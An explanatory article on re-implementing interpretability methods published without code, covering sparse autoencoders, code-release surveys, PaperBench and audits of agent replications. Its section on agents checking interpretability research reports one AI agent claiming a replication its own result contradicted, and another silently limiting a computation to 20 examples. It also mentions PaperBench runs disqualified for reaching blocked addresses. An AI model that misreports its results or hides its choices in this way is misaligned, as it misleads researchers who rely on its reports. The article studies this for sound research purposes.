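# Interpretability methods published without code: re-implementation, fair comparison and peer review

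## What a method description leaves out, and how often code is missing

An interpretability method is a procedure for explaining what a trained neural network does, such as which parts of an input pushed the network towards its output or what the numbers inside it stand for. The network under study is called the subject model. Researchers usually publish a new method as a paper that describes the idea, gives a few equations and shows some results. The official implementation, meaning the code the authors used or released, is not always available. Without it, anyone who wants to use the method, test it or compare another method with it must write new code from the description. The quality of this re-implementation depends heavily on how much of the original procedure the paper describes.

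### Two methods and the choices inside them

Two programmers can follow the same formula for a gradient map, one of the simplest interpretability methods, and draw visibly different maps. A gradient map is an attribution method, which means it scores how much each input or internal unit contributed to an output. In a network that classifies images, the programmer chooses the score S for one class, such as "dog", and computes the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ for every pixel value xᵢ. This derivative is the rate at which S changes as that pixel value changes. The programmer then draws the derivatives as a picture, with the large ones bright. The method requires no training, and standard deep-learning libraries compute the derivatives in a few lines of code. But the formula doesn't specify whether S is the raw score or the probability that the network computes from it. A colour image also has three values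 per pixel, and the formula doesn't specify how to merge their three derivatives into one or whether to keep their signs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves much more open, because the method is itself a neural network that somebody must train. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small language model built by their company, Anthropic. One layer of that model (an MLP layer, a standard component of language models) has 512 artificial neurons, and on each fragment of text these take on 512 values, the activations. Single neurons were hard to interpret. One of them responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. The SAE re-expresses the 512 values as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary that is usually much larger. With x for the vector of activations, it computes

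f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder matrix E turns the activations into feature activations f, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary, turns f back into an approximate copy x̂ of the original. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

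loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most features to zero on any one input. A larger λ gives a sparser and less accurate description. Researchers measure sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on one input. Bricken and colleagues also hold every column of D at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

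A short description of a method can leave out details needed to re-implement it. Bricken and colleagues give theirs in the paper's appendix. They trained on about 8 billion activation vectors, in batches of 8,192 over a million steps, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They also revived dead features, which had stopped activating and were wasting space in the dictionary, using a procedure that a reader could not infer from the loss function. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they found the dead features and pointed them at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They scaled each revived encoder vector to a fifth of the average length of the live ones and reset the optimizer's stored values for every weight they had changed.

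Even this long appendix is inconsistent. The printed formula sums the squared error over the vector's 512 elements, but the note beneath it describes a mean. Taking the mean makes the error term 512 times smaller, so the same λ penalises features 512 times as heavily relative to the error. The official training code would show which version was used.

Later methods build on the same design. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers or several models at once, with one shared set of features. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features also help predict the outputs of later MLP layers.

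### What authors can release

Between a bare paper and a complete release there are many intermediate cases, and they support different checks.

| Released | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the equations and the argument are coherent | Any setting the authors did not write down |
| Pseudocode | The order and logic of the steps | Numerical details and default values |
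| Trained weights | The learned features themselves, given code to run them | How training produced them |
| Inference code | How the method treats a new input; with the weights, the reported scores | Whether the recipe works a second time |
| Training code | The settings actually used, and whether a fresh run gives similar results | Effects of data the authors kept back |
| Data | Whether the selection or splitting of examples shaped the result | How the authors processed the data, if the code is missing |
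| Logs | Whether training settled down, and whether the numbers match a recorded run | Whether the logs are genuine |

Most of the table's distinctions don't apply to a gradient map, which has no weights of its own, so the inference code is the whole method. For an SAE, the difference between weights and training code matters a great deal. In *Position*, a paper on making machine-learning results easier to verify, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out that weights alone reveal little about the training scheme or data. They want conferences to collect logs, which can supply some of this information. For instance, reviewers can use logs to spot a checkpoint that someone picked because it happened to score well.

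Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, describe the problems that missing information causes for someone rebuilding a method. Without code or pseudocode, the algorithm itself is ambiguous. If the experimental settings are missing, the rebuilder has to search for them, which takes computation. If the hardware and software versions are unstated, differences in them can shift results enough to change a conclusion when the margin between two methods is small.

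A linked repository can also be incomplete. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated checker for interpretability research. In one repository, the checker found neither the code that trained the probes (small classifiers that read information out of activations) nor the scripts for the adversarial tests. A user could run some of the experiments but would have to write their own code for the others.

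### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's results again with the authors' code and data. Replication means testing the paper's finding with new code, and sometimes with a new model or new data. A re-implementation is new code for the paper's method, and it is faithful if it computes what the original method computes, within stated tolerances. If no official code exists, reproduction is impossible, and researchers must re-implement the method before they can test the finding.

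Papers do not use these terms consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, uses "reproduced" for results confirmed with the authors' own materials and "replicated" for results confirmed with independently developed ones. ACM used the terms the other way round until 2020, when it announced the swap in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. It did not change existing badges, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge now. Coakley and colleagues do not distinguish between the terms. A sentence such as "the method failed to replicate" therefore needs checking, because it may mean that the official code did not run or that someone's new code gave different numbers.

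The SAE paper by Bricken and colleagues includes an early replication in the strict sense. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained his own autoencoder on a different one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with the paper. He reported that the core results seemed to hold and that a significant fraction of his features were interpretable. He also found no dead features, whereas the original team had needed a procedure for reviving them. Both the model and the code were different, so either could explain the discrepancy.

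### How often the code is missing

The large surveys of released code cover machine learning as a whole. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identified code for 20.5% of the papers from ten leading conferences in the 2010s, and 8.1% of those repositories were already inaccessible.

Hicsonmez and colleagues did the same for 2021 to 2025 at two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, and three general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They downloaded the roughly 55,000 accepted papers and extracted every web address. A language model chose the address most likely to hold each paper's code. The researchers then tried to download the repository, following links through project pages if needed. The language model read the downloaded files and labelled whether they included training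 code, test code and weights. The researchers revised the model's instructions until its labels matched human judgement on 100 papers. They did not test the finished procedure on a fresh sample, and they report that it tends to overcount slightly.

By this method, between 41% and 51% of the papers accepted in 2025 had training or test code, depending on the conference. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences, but their counts, converted here into shares of accepted papers, support a narrower claim. The comparison year is 2024, except for ICCV, which meets every other year.

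| Venue | Training or test code | Training code |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% → 44.1% | 43.2% → 38.7% |
| ICCV (from 2023) | 47.9% → 41.0% | 46.0% → 35.0% |
| ICLR | 52.2% → 51.3% | 48.6% → 45.2% |
| ICML | 43.7% → 44.5% | 40.2% → 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% → 49.3% | 47.1% → 36.4% |

In the first column, only the two vision conferences show a clear fall. ICML rises, and ICLR's small drop disappears if the percentage is calculated from the papers the team managed to download, which gives 53.0% in both years.

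NeurIPS is harder to judge. Failed clones there rose from 858 to 2,067 in a year, while the number of accepted papers grew by less than a third. That could mean more links were dead or empty, but the language model also reported a code link in 96% of the 2025 papers, against 73% in 2023, which looks too high. The conference's checklist may be one reason. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), for example, includes the checklist at the end, with a link to the NeurIPS policy on code. A program looking for code addresses could easily mistake that link for a repository and then fail to clone it.

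The combined NeurIPS figure for 2025 is odd in the other direction. About 85% of the 2024 papers with any code had both training and test code, but the 2025 counts imply only 54%. If the overlap had stayed at the 2024 level, about 41% of the 2025 papers would have any code instead of 49%, and the decline would be real and large. A simple error in the table might explain the discrepancy.

The second column supports the claim better, since training code became scarcer at every venue, though only barely at ICML. That decline is also more worrying for anyone who needs to rebuild a trained method such as an SAE. Timing can also distort these figures. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey of seven papers on detecting AI-made images, notes that some authors published partial code and completed it only after other people asked. The newest papers in any count have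 had the least time for this, while old papers lose repositories as links die, so the two effects bias the trend in opposite directions.

The share of papers found to have code depends at least as much on the counting rule as on the year. Coakley and colleagues examined 56,800 papers from five conferences, including the three in the clone-based count (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and found open code in 69% of the empirical papers of 2024, up from 13% in 2014. They accepted any mention of a link in the text and did not test whether it worked. In the clone-based count, a quarter or more of the links detected at those three venues in 2024 failed, which could explain much of the gap between the two counts. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that an earlier count, which looked only at abstracts, found code for 20% of the papers at the same three conferences. "About half" is a fair summary for recent papers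 if the code must still be available.

None of these figures is specific to interpretability. Hicsonmez and colleagues sorted papers into ten topics, the closest of which is a broad class for trustworthy, fair and robust machine learning. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of explainable language processing, reports that many projects had shared code and far fewer had shared data, but gives no percentage. The share of interpretability papers with code could be well above or below one half.

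In the five-conference study, papers with public code also received more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. The study's authors stress that this is a correlation. Code may attract users who then cite the paper, but well-staffed groups may also be more likely to both release code and write papers that people cite.

### Why authors withhold code

Hicsonmez and colleagues list the reasons they most often encounter for not releasing code: authors have had no time to clean it up, the person who wrote it has left, or a company does not want to disclose it, for legal or security reasons or to slow down competitors. They find lack of time a weak excuse now that coding assistants can tidy the code, but they concede that most of the work is making sure that a stranger can install the program and get results consistent with the paper.

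They argue that commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold code. If the paper contains enough to rebuild the method, withholding the code gains the company only a little time, and if it does not, the paper has little scientific value. This argument is a little too simple, because a description can be sufficient in principle and still leave a competitor with weeks of work and a large computing bill. In a fast-moving field, the company may want that delay. Coakley and colleagues make a similar case for release but admit that shared code could erode the authors' lead in follow-up work.

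Coakley and colleagues, however, found no clear gap in documentation between papers with an industry author and purely academic papers. They compared the two groups on seven kinds of documentation, including code, across venues and years. Papers with an industry author did better in 200 comparisons and purely academic papers in 177, a difference that chance can explain. Secrecy could still play a part, since companies may not publish the work they most want to protect.

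Anthropic's record shows how much practice can vary within one organisation. For the 2023 SAE paper it published a description, the long appendix of training advice and an interactive browser of the learned features. The researchers trained their language model on the Pile, a public dataset, to make the experiments easier to reproduce. But it was Nanda who gave outsiders two trained autoencoders and a training program, which he called very rough. Written descriptions rarely record the work of iterating on algorithms and hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. According to the paper's statement of contributions, it is hard to convey how much of this work two of its authors did.

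In May 2026, by contrast, the company released the training code for a method, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. The method, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. kitft's *NLA Models* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face holds versions for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Having the trained weights saves substantial money, since the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors for Gemma-3-27B. The release does not cover everything in the paper, whose main results concern Anthropic's closed Claude models. Activations from chat transcripts also made up half the data in the reinforcement-learning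 stage for the open models, a weighting the team did not use for Claude.

Other researchers have already used the method in two ways. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged, on activations translated from other models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) needed an autoencoder for a different model, Qwen3-8B, so it trained one from the published recipe, with its own choice of layer, batch size and learning rate.

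## How often a paper alone is enough to rebuild a method

The best estimate of how often a method can be rebuilt from its description comes from one person's work in general machine learning. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to implement 255 papers without reading their authors' code. Each paper proposed at least one new algorithm, and Raff first attempted each one between 2012 and 2017. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

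A success meant that Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Some claims needed looser rules. For a claimed 700-fold speed-up, 300-fold was close enough because it was the same order of magnitude. If a paper ranked its algorithm against others, the new code had to match at least 90% of the algorithm's rankings. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones and judged outputs such as generated images by eye. These rules are sensible for deciding whether a paper's conclusions hold, but they are too loose to show that the new code performs the same computation as the original, since two different computations can easily agree to within 10%.

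### What went with success

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten of them were related to success. The table gives the counts for four.

| Feature | Value | Papers rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Pseudocode | Close to real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
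| | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | High-level but mostly complete | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Hyperparameters | Stated | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Partly stated | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| | Not stated | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Emphasis | Empirical | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Balanced | 65 of 91 (71%) |
| | Theoretical | 31 of 84 (37%) |

The number of readings, which Raff calls readability, was the strongest predictor, but it is partly circular. Raff counted how many times he read a paper before he believed he had implemented the whole algorithm, and people tend to reread papers that are hard to implement. The hyperparameter row is more useful in practice, because a reader can check a paper for hyperparameters before starting to implement it. Hyperparameters counted as "stated" only if the paper gave the final values for each dataset, or the range searched and the rule for choosing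 values from it; mentioning a grid search was not enough.

Papers with no pseudocode were reproduced more often than papers with a terse list of steps. Raff's explanation is that authors who manage without pseudocode have explained the algorithm properly in the text, whereas readers of a terse list have to keep going back to other parts of the paper.

Raff failed to rebuild any of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to clusters during the period.

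Raff rebuilt 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. He had not looked at any released code, so this compares only the papers' text. Authors who share code do not seem to write much fuller descriptions than authors who don't.

### When the authors answered

For 50 papers, Raff wrote to the authors, often to ask about an unclear or missing detail. He got replies about 26 of the papers and rebuilt 22 of those. He rebuilt one of the 24 papers whose authors did not reply.

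The replies may not fully explain the difference in success. Raff suggests that an answer could also have motivated him to keep going, and authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. The very low rate of one success in 24 suggests that he mostly wrote to authors when he was already stuck.

Of the 162 successes, 140 involved no reply from an author. If the other 22 depended on a reply, the paper alone was enough for 55% of the 255 papers, rather than the headline 64%.

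Even 55% may be too high for a typical paper. Raff chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing, and a sizeable share described well-known algorithms that were also explained in lecture notes and elsewhere. He also dropped any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding. This kept his attempts independent, but it probably also excluded failures, because people tend to open the official code when their own version won't work.

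Raff was the only implementer, so someone else might have succeeded where he failed. He warns that people with other training would find different papers hard. He rebuilt 27 of 28 deep-learning papers and none of the six Bayesian ones. Feature importance, the category closest to interpretability, contained only one paper, which he rebuilt.

Raff did not record why each failure happened, but from memory he lists ambiguous notation, missing steps, loss functions published without their gradients, and small unmentioned details that changed the results a lot. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. Some papers took years, the longest four and a half years of on-and-off work, so the success rate also depends on when the implementer gives up.

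### Highly cited papers with a 40-hour limit

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, allowed 40 hours of work per paper and did not contact authors. They started from 30 highly cited empirical AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. Seven of the remaining 22 papers had public code and data, and 15 had public data only.

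| | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team confirmed 86% of the papers with code and 33% of those without. The 33% figure is the relevant one for re-implementation, because the team had to write those methods from scratch.

"Full success" is a weaker result than it sounds, because it requires only that every experiment the team finished agreed with the original in its numbers or its conclusion. Teams often finished only a few. Among the five full successes with code, teams completed between 10% and 86% of the experiments. A partial success required only one matching experiment.

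One of the 15 data-only papers was an early work of interpretability research, Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 paper on visualising what image networks detect. The team completed none of the paper's 20 experiments and recorded no results. It gave lack of time as the reason, but it also used that label when an experiment needed more hardware than it had, so this case is weak evidence about how well the paper describes its method.

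The sample is very small. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97% for six out of seven, and from 15% to 58% for five out of 15. Coakley and colleagues nevertheless applied the two rates to papers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how reproducibility has changed. Their estimate rises because more papers now share code and data, but it assumes that the rates measured on these 22 papers hold for every year, which nobody has checked.

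The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Gundersen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions of the implementation in 12 of the 22 papers, and code resolves such ambiguity even when it is messy. Poorly documented or partly missing code did not prevent success in their sample. Compiled code, which people can't read, did not help in either of the two cases where it was the only code shared.

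Raff's result also suggests that the benefit probably comes from having the code itself. If authors who release code wrote better papers, he should have reproduced their papers clearly more often even without opening the code, and he did not.

Raff's 63.5% and Gundersen and colleagues' 33% success rates for rebuilding methods without code are hard to compare directly. Raff had years, wrote to authors and often worked on familiar algorithms, but he required 75% of a paper's claims to be reproduced. Gundersen and colleagues had 40 hours and a much easier test. They also misread Raff's results when they say that contacting authors raised his rate from 63.5% to 84%. The 84% covers only the 26 papers whose authors replied, and those papers are already counted in the 63.5%.

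### How PaperBench grades AI agents

Both studies depended on very patient people. AI agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) can now make such attempts in hours. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, tests how well agents do this using 20 papers that received spotlight or oral presentations at the ICML conference in 2024.

The agent receives the paper and must produce a repository with a script that runs all the experiments. It may browse the internet, but it may not use the authors' repository or any other replication online. A monitor searches the agents' logs for the blocked addresses, which led the team to disqualify ten of 646 runs. Afterwards, the team runs the agent's script on a fresh machine so that the agent cannot pass off typed-in numbers as results.

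The team wrote a grading rubric for each paper together with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the paper's contributions have been replicated, and the branches divide this into smaller requirements until a grader can answer yes or no to each. For example, one requirement is that the code rescales a reward and sorts it into 32 bins. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these yes-or-no items. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the top is the result for the paper.

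Some items cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. A language model grades them. Compared with human graders, it achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.83 overall, but only 0.72 on whether code is correct, which it has to judge by reading alone.

PaperBench gives agents a more complete specification than a paper alone would, which makes replication easier. The team excluded papers that lacked the detail needed for a replication, and gave agents an addendum in which the original authors cleared up ambiguities. It also excluded papers that depended on closed models or needed several machines for training. Of the 42 authors the team approached, 20 agreed to take part. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a well-specified replication, and is much less informative about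 replication from an incomplete specification.

### Code that looks right and results that match

The first scores date from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. The best agent in the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% with instructions that made it keep working. The team also hired eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were studying for one. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1.

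More interesting is where the points came from:

| | Code looks correct | Code ran | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, 20 papers | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Even the human experts, who satisfied most of the coding requirements, matched less than a tenth of the results, partly because the experiments take a long time to run. The gap is still a good reason to distrust any score based on reading code.

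Many later scores reflect only whether the code looks correct, without running it. Starace and colleagues released a cheaper version of PaperBench, PaperBench Code-Dev, that grades this way. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev and stopped some agents after an hour because longer runs had brought little improvement.

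A system called HiRAS led Wizwand's April 2026 leaderboard for the code-only version, *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, with 64.1%. A competing system, PaperCoder, scored 51.1%. Both used a Claude Sonnet model. With Qwen3-Coder, HiRAS fell to 45.7% and PaperCoder to 36.9%, so the choice of language model matters about as much as the pipeline around it.

The LLM Stats leaderboard lists a score of 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without specifying the version of the benchmark. It is probably a code-only score, since it is very close to the best of those. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2-Codex on a ten-paper subset. These scores are hard to compare, and newer models have come out since, so they give only a lower bound on what agents can do now.

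One of PaperBench's 20 papers is interpretability research, on how DPO, a method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences, makes a model's output less toxic. Averaged over three attempts, o1 scored 30% on this paper, somewhat above its overall average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18%, somewhat below. The three o1 attempts ranged from 20% to 44%. One paper with this much variation is too little evidence to tell whether interpretability work is easier or harder for agents than other machine learning. The paper also mostly applies existing tools to a question about a model, so rebuilding it is a different task from rebuilding a new SAE or attribution method.

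### Agents that check interpretability research

*The Story is Not the Science* covers a larger sample of interpretability work. Its automated checker, MechEvalAgent, graded 30 research outputs, of which ten were an AI agent's attempts to replicate known results, ten were an agent's investigations of open questions, and ten were repositories by human researchers. MechEvalAgent ran the code and used a checklist to assess whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the results could be reproduced, and whether the findings carried over to new models or data.

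More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on whether the conclusions fit the evidence. Most of the main results could still be fine, because a block of code that crashes counts as a failure even if the next block fixes the problem, and so does code that repeats earlier work. MechEvalAgent graded each output three times and counted a single failing grade as a failure. Its verdicts on repeated code agreed with human graders' only 30% to 40% of the time, although overall agreement was above 80%.

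In one case, an AI agent tried to replicate a published account of how a language model completes three-letter acronyms. It identified a circuit, meaning a small set of the model's internal components that together produce the behaviour, and reported a logit correlation of 0.66. This correlation measures how well the circuit accounts for the model's output scores. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and it got the same discrepancy in all three runs. The discrepancy came from one line of the first agent's code, which computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The first agent hadn't mentioned this, and the replicating agent followed the written plan and used the whole dataset.

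The new number was better than the old one, so nobody had an obvious reason to look for a mistake, and the human graders reported no problem with this output. The cause was easy to find because the code was available. MechEvalAgent's replicating agent had the plan and the code but not the final report, so this did not test rebuilding from a paper. With only the report, a reader would have seen 0.66 in one place and 0.72 in another, and could have attributed the difference to anything from the model version to the choice of circuit.

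Another of the agent's replications went wrong in a more worrying way. The agent was testing the best-known circuit in the field, which lets the small language model GPT-2 work out who receives something in a sentence. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over a drink, for example, the model predicts that the drink goes to Mary. The agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported the published account, but in its own test the circuit reached −4.2% of the full model's performance, which contradicts that conclusion. *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that the agent may have remembered the answer from its training data. With famous results, there is a particular risk that an agent will report a successful replication that its experiment did not support.

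In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) rebuilt parts of the same study with a new software toolkit. They found the same three attention heads (components that move information between words) to be the main contributors to the right answer. The original study also described a second group of heads that acts through these three. The rebuilt version reproduced that effect for two of the three heads, but for the third the effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

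They also rebuilt a study of directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Adding such a direction to false statements had an effect of 0.88, compared with 0.85 in the original, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.97. The study's classifiers matched less closely, with accuracy differing from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points.

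### Testing a claim without the paper

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave three AI systems only the claims of 16 recent interpretability papers. The systems had to design and run their own experiments without seeing the papers or their code. Three human experts and two language models then graded how reliable each experiment was, based on whether the system had used data properly, chosen suitable methods and controls, run what it reported running, and drawn conclusions that followed from the results.

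The team's own system, Mechanist, scored highest. The human experts gave it between 83% and 92% on the four criteria. That was about 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 31 to 38 points more than AI Scientist, an earlier system. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and misplaced files before it reached the experiment.

This set-up tests whether a finding holds. If an agent knows only that a certain set of components controls some behaviour, and confirms this with its own experiment, that is good evidence for the claim, perhaps better than repeating the original procedure with its flaws. But it is no evidence about whether the paper describes its method completely, because the agent never read the description and could get full marks with an entirely different method.

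In one experiment on steering a model's behaviour, the appropriate method was Recursive Feature Machines. Mechanist used it, but Claude Code used Contrastive Activation Addition instead and lost marks. Mechanist's advantage came partly from a library of 32 interpretability methods with working code and instructions, so it did not need to rebuild those methods from text. Its success is therefore also an argument for releasing code, since an agent can only have such a library if somebody has already written the implementations.

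### What cheaper attempts can and cannot settle

Costs have fallen quickly. In early 2025, a 12-hour attempt by o1 at one PaperBench paper cost about $400, plus $66 for grading. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that getting started on interpretability research often takes a few dollars and a good prompt. They present a tool by Zach Goldfine that lets users ask a coding agent to replicate a paper on a chosen model and submit the result to a shared collection. Goldfine's first example is a draft replication, on six small open models, of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts. A comparison with replications done by hand is wanted but has not been done.

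At these prices, a researcher can commission several independent re-implementations of the same paper. If they all behave alike, the paper probably describes the method well enough to rebuild it. If they differ, the differences show which sentences left a choice open. But copies of the same language model are likely to fill a gap with the same guess, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different training.

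An agent cannot recover information that was never published. It has to guess any missing value, as a person would, and its guess may be less careful. In the steering experiment, Claude Code picked one fixed strength for the intervention, while Mechanist tried several on separate data. The guess can also be hard to notice, as with the 20 examples in the acronym study, unless the agent records every choice that the paper did not specify.

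Being able to test many variants quickly helps most when the paper reports numbers to check them against. For example, the SAE paper by Bricken and colleagues leaves open the choice between a sum and a mean. If the paper gives λ and the resulting L0, an agent can train both versions and see which one comes close to that L0. A gradient map can't be checked this way if the paper shows only a few pictures and doesn't explain how the three colour channels were merged. An agent can draw every variant in a minute, but several of them may look equally like the figure.

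## Missing settings and wrong equations in attribution methods

Attribution methods are short enough that one can trace exactly how a description misleads people who re-implement them. For example, Wang and Wang published a contrastive explanation method for image classifiers in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) with no link to working code. On the conference's checklist, they answered "No" to whether they had included the code and to whether they had specified all the training details. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge re-implemented the method and recorded the obstacles they met in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025).

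### The weighted contrast

Most attribution methods explain one class score at a time, which works badly when two classes depend on the same pixels. In an example from Wang and Wang, a classifier gives a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. GradCAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, highlights the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels marked as evidence against "albatross" should raise the albatross probability. It fell below 0.05 when Wang and Wang blurred the pixels GradCAM had marked, and rose to 0.835 when they used their own map.

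Their map subtracts the explanations of the rival classes. Let yₛ be the network's raw score (logit) for class s, and φₛ the attribution map for that score. The weighted contrast for the target class t is

φ_weighted = φₜ − Σₛ αₛ φₛ, with αₛ = exp(yₛ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

where both sums run over all classes except t. The weights add up to one, and the strongest rivals get most of the weight.

This turns out to be a familiar quantity. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, pₜ = exp(yₜ) / Σ exp(yₖ), this time summing over all classes, so αₛ equals pₛ / (1 − pₜ). The derivative of pₜ is pₜ(1 − pₜ) with respect to its own logit and −pₜpₛ with respect to a rival's. If the maps are plain gradients, the chain rule gives

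∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ)∇yₜ − Σₛ pₜpₛ∇yₛ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) [∇yₜ − Σₛ αₛ∇yₛ]

The term in brackets is the weighted contrast. The factor in front of it is the same for every pixel in an image, so the weighted contrast is proportional to the gradient of the softmax probability.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first class is the target. The other two classes have weights 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If a pixel's gradients for the three logits are 2, 1 and 3, its weighted contrast is 2 − 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.5. The gradient of the target probability is 0.24 × 2 − 0.18 × 1 − 0.06 × 3 = 0.12, which is the weighted contrast multiplied by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The weighted contrast is zero for a pixel that raises all three logits equally.

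A programmer can therefore compute the map with one backward pass from the probability, instead of one pass per class. Eriksson and colleagues missed this on their first readings, partly because the paper presents the weighted contrast as a new method.

The shortcut works only if the underlying method is linear in the gradient. GradCAM normally ends with a ReLU, which Wang and Wang removed. If a pixel scores −1 for the target and −3 for a single rival, the contrast is 2. Leaving the ReLU in sets both scores to zero before the subtraction, so the contrast is also zero.

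### What the paper got wrong or left out

In one experiment, Wang and Wang slightly changed the pixels of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the direction given by the sign of each map. They did this in 1, 2 or 10 steps on nine networks and measured the change in the target's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. They reported a limit of ε = 0.001 on the change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

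They had actually used 0.003, which Eriksson and colleagues learned only by contacting them. For changes this small, the effect on the logit is roughly proportional to ε, so correct code run at the printed value should produce effects about a third of the published size. Someone who trusted the paper would probably look for a bug in their own code.

The update equations were also wrong. With a for the step size (ε divided by the number of steps), Wang and Wang printed

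xₙ₊₁ ← xₙ + a · sign(φ(x))

xₙ₊₁ ← clamp(xₙ₊₁, min(x − ε, 0), max(x + ε, 1))

and Eriksson and colleagues corrected this to

xₙ₊₁ ← xₙ + a · sign(φ(xₙ))

xₙ₊₁ ← clamp(xₙ₊₁, max(x₀ − ε, 0), min(x₀ + ε, 1))

Here x₀ is the original image, and the clamp moves any value outside the two bounds to the nearer bound. For a pixel at 0.5 and ε = 0.003, the printed bounds are 0 and 1, so they don't limit the change. The correct bounds are 0.497 and 0.503.

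The clamping error hardly matters here, although it looks the worse of the two. The steps add up to ε, so no pixel can move further than ε anyway. With the printed formula, only pixels that are almost black or almost white can go out of range, by at most 0.003. The error would matter much more if someone reused the formula with larger steps.

The index error changes the experiment. If x means the original image, the program computes the map once and takes every step in the same direction, so 1, 2 and 10 steps all end at the same image. An attentive reader could work out that the map has to be recomputed at each step, because comparing the three settings would otherwise be pointless, but could not have discovered the wrong ε by similar reasoning.

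For a second set of experiments, Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16, a standard image network, on photographs of 200 bird species. They did not mention using the variant with batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network. Eriksson and colleagues found this and some training settings in a partial repository on GitHub.

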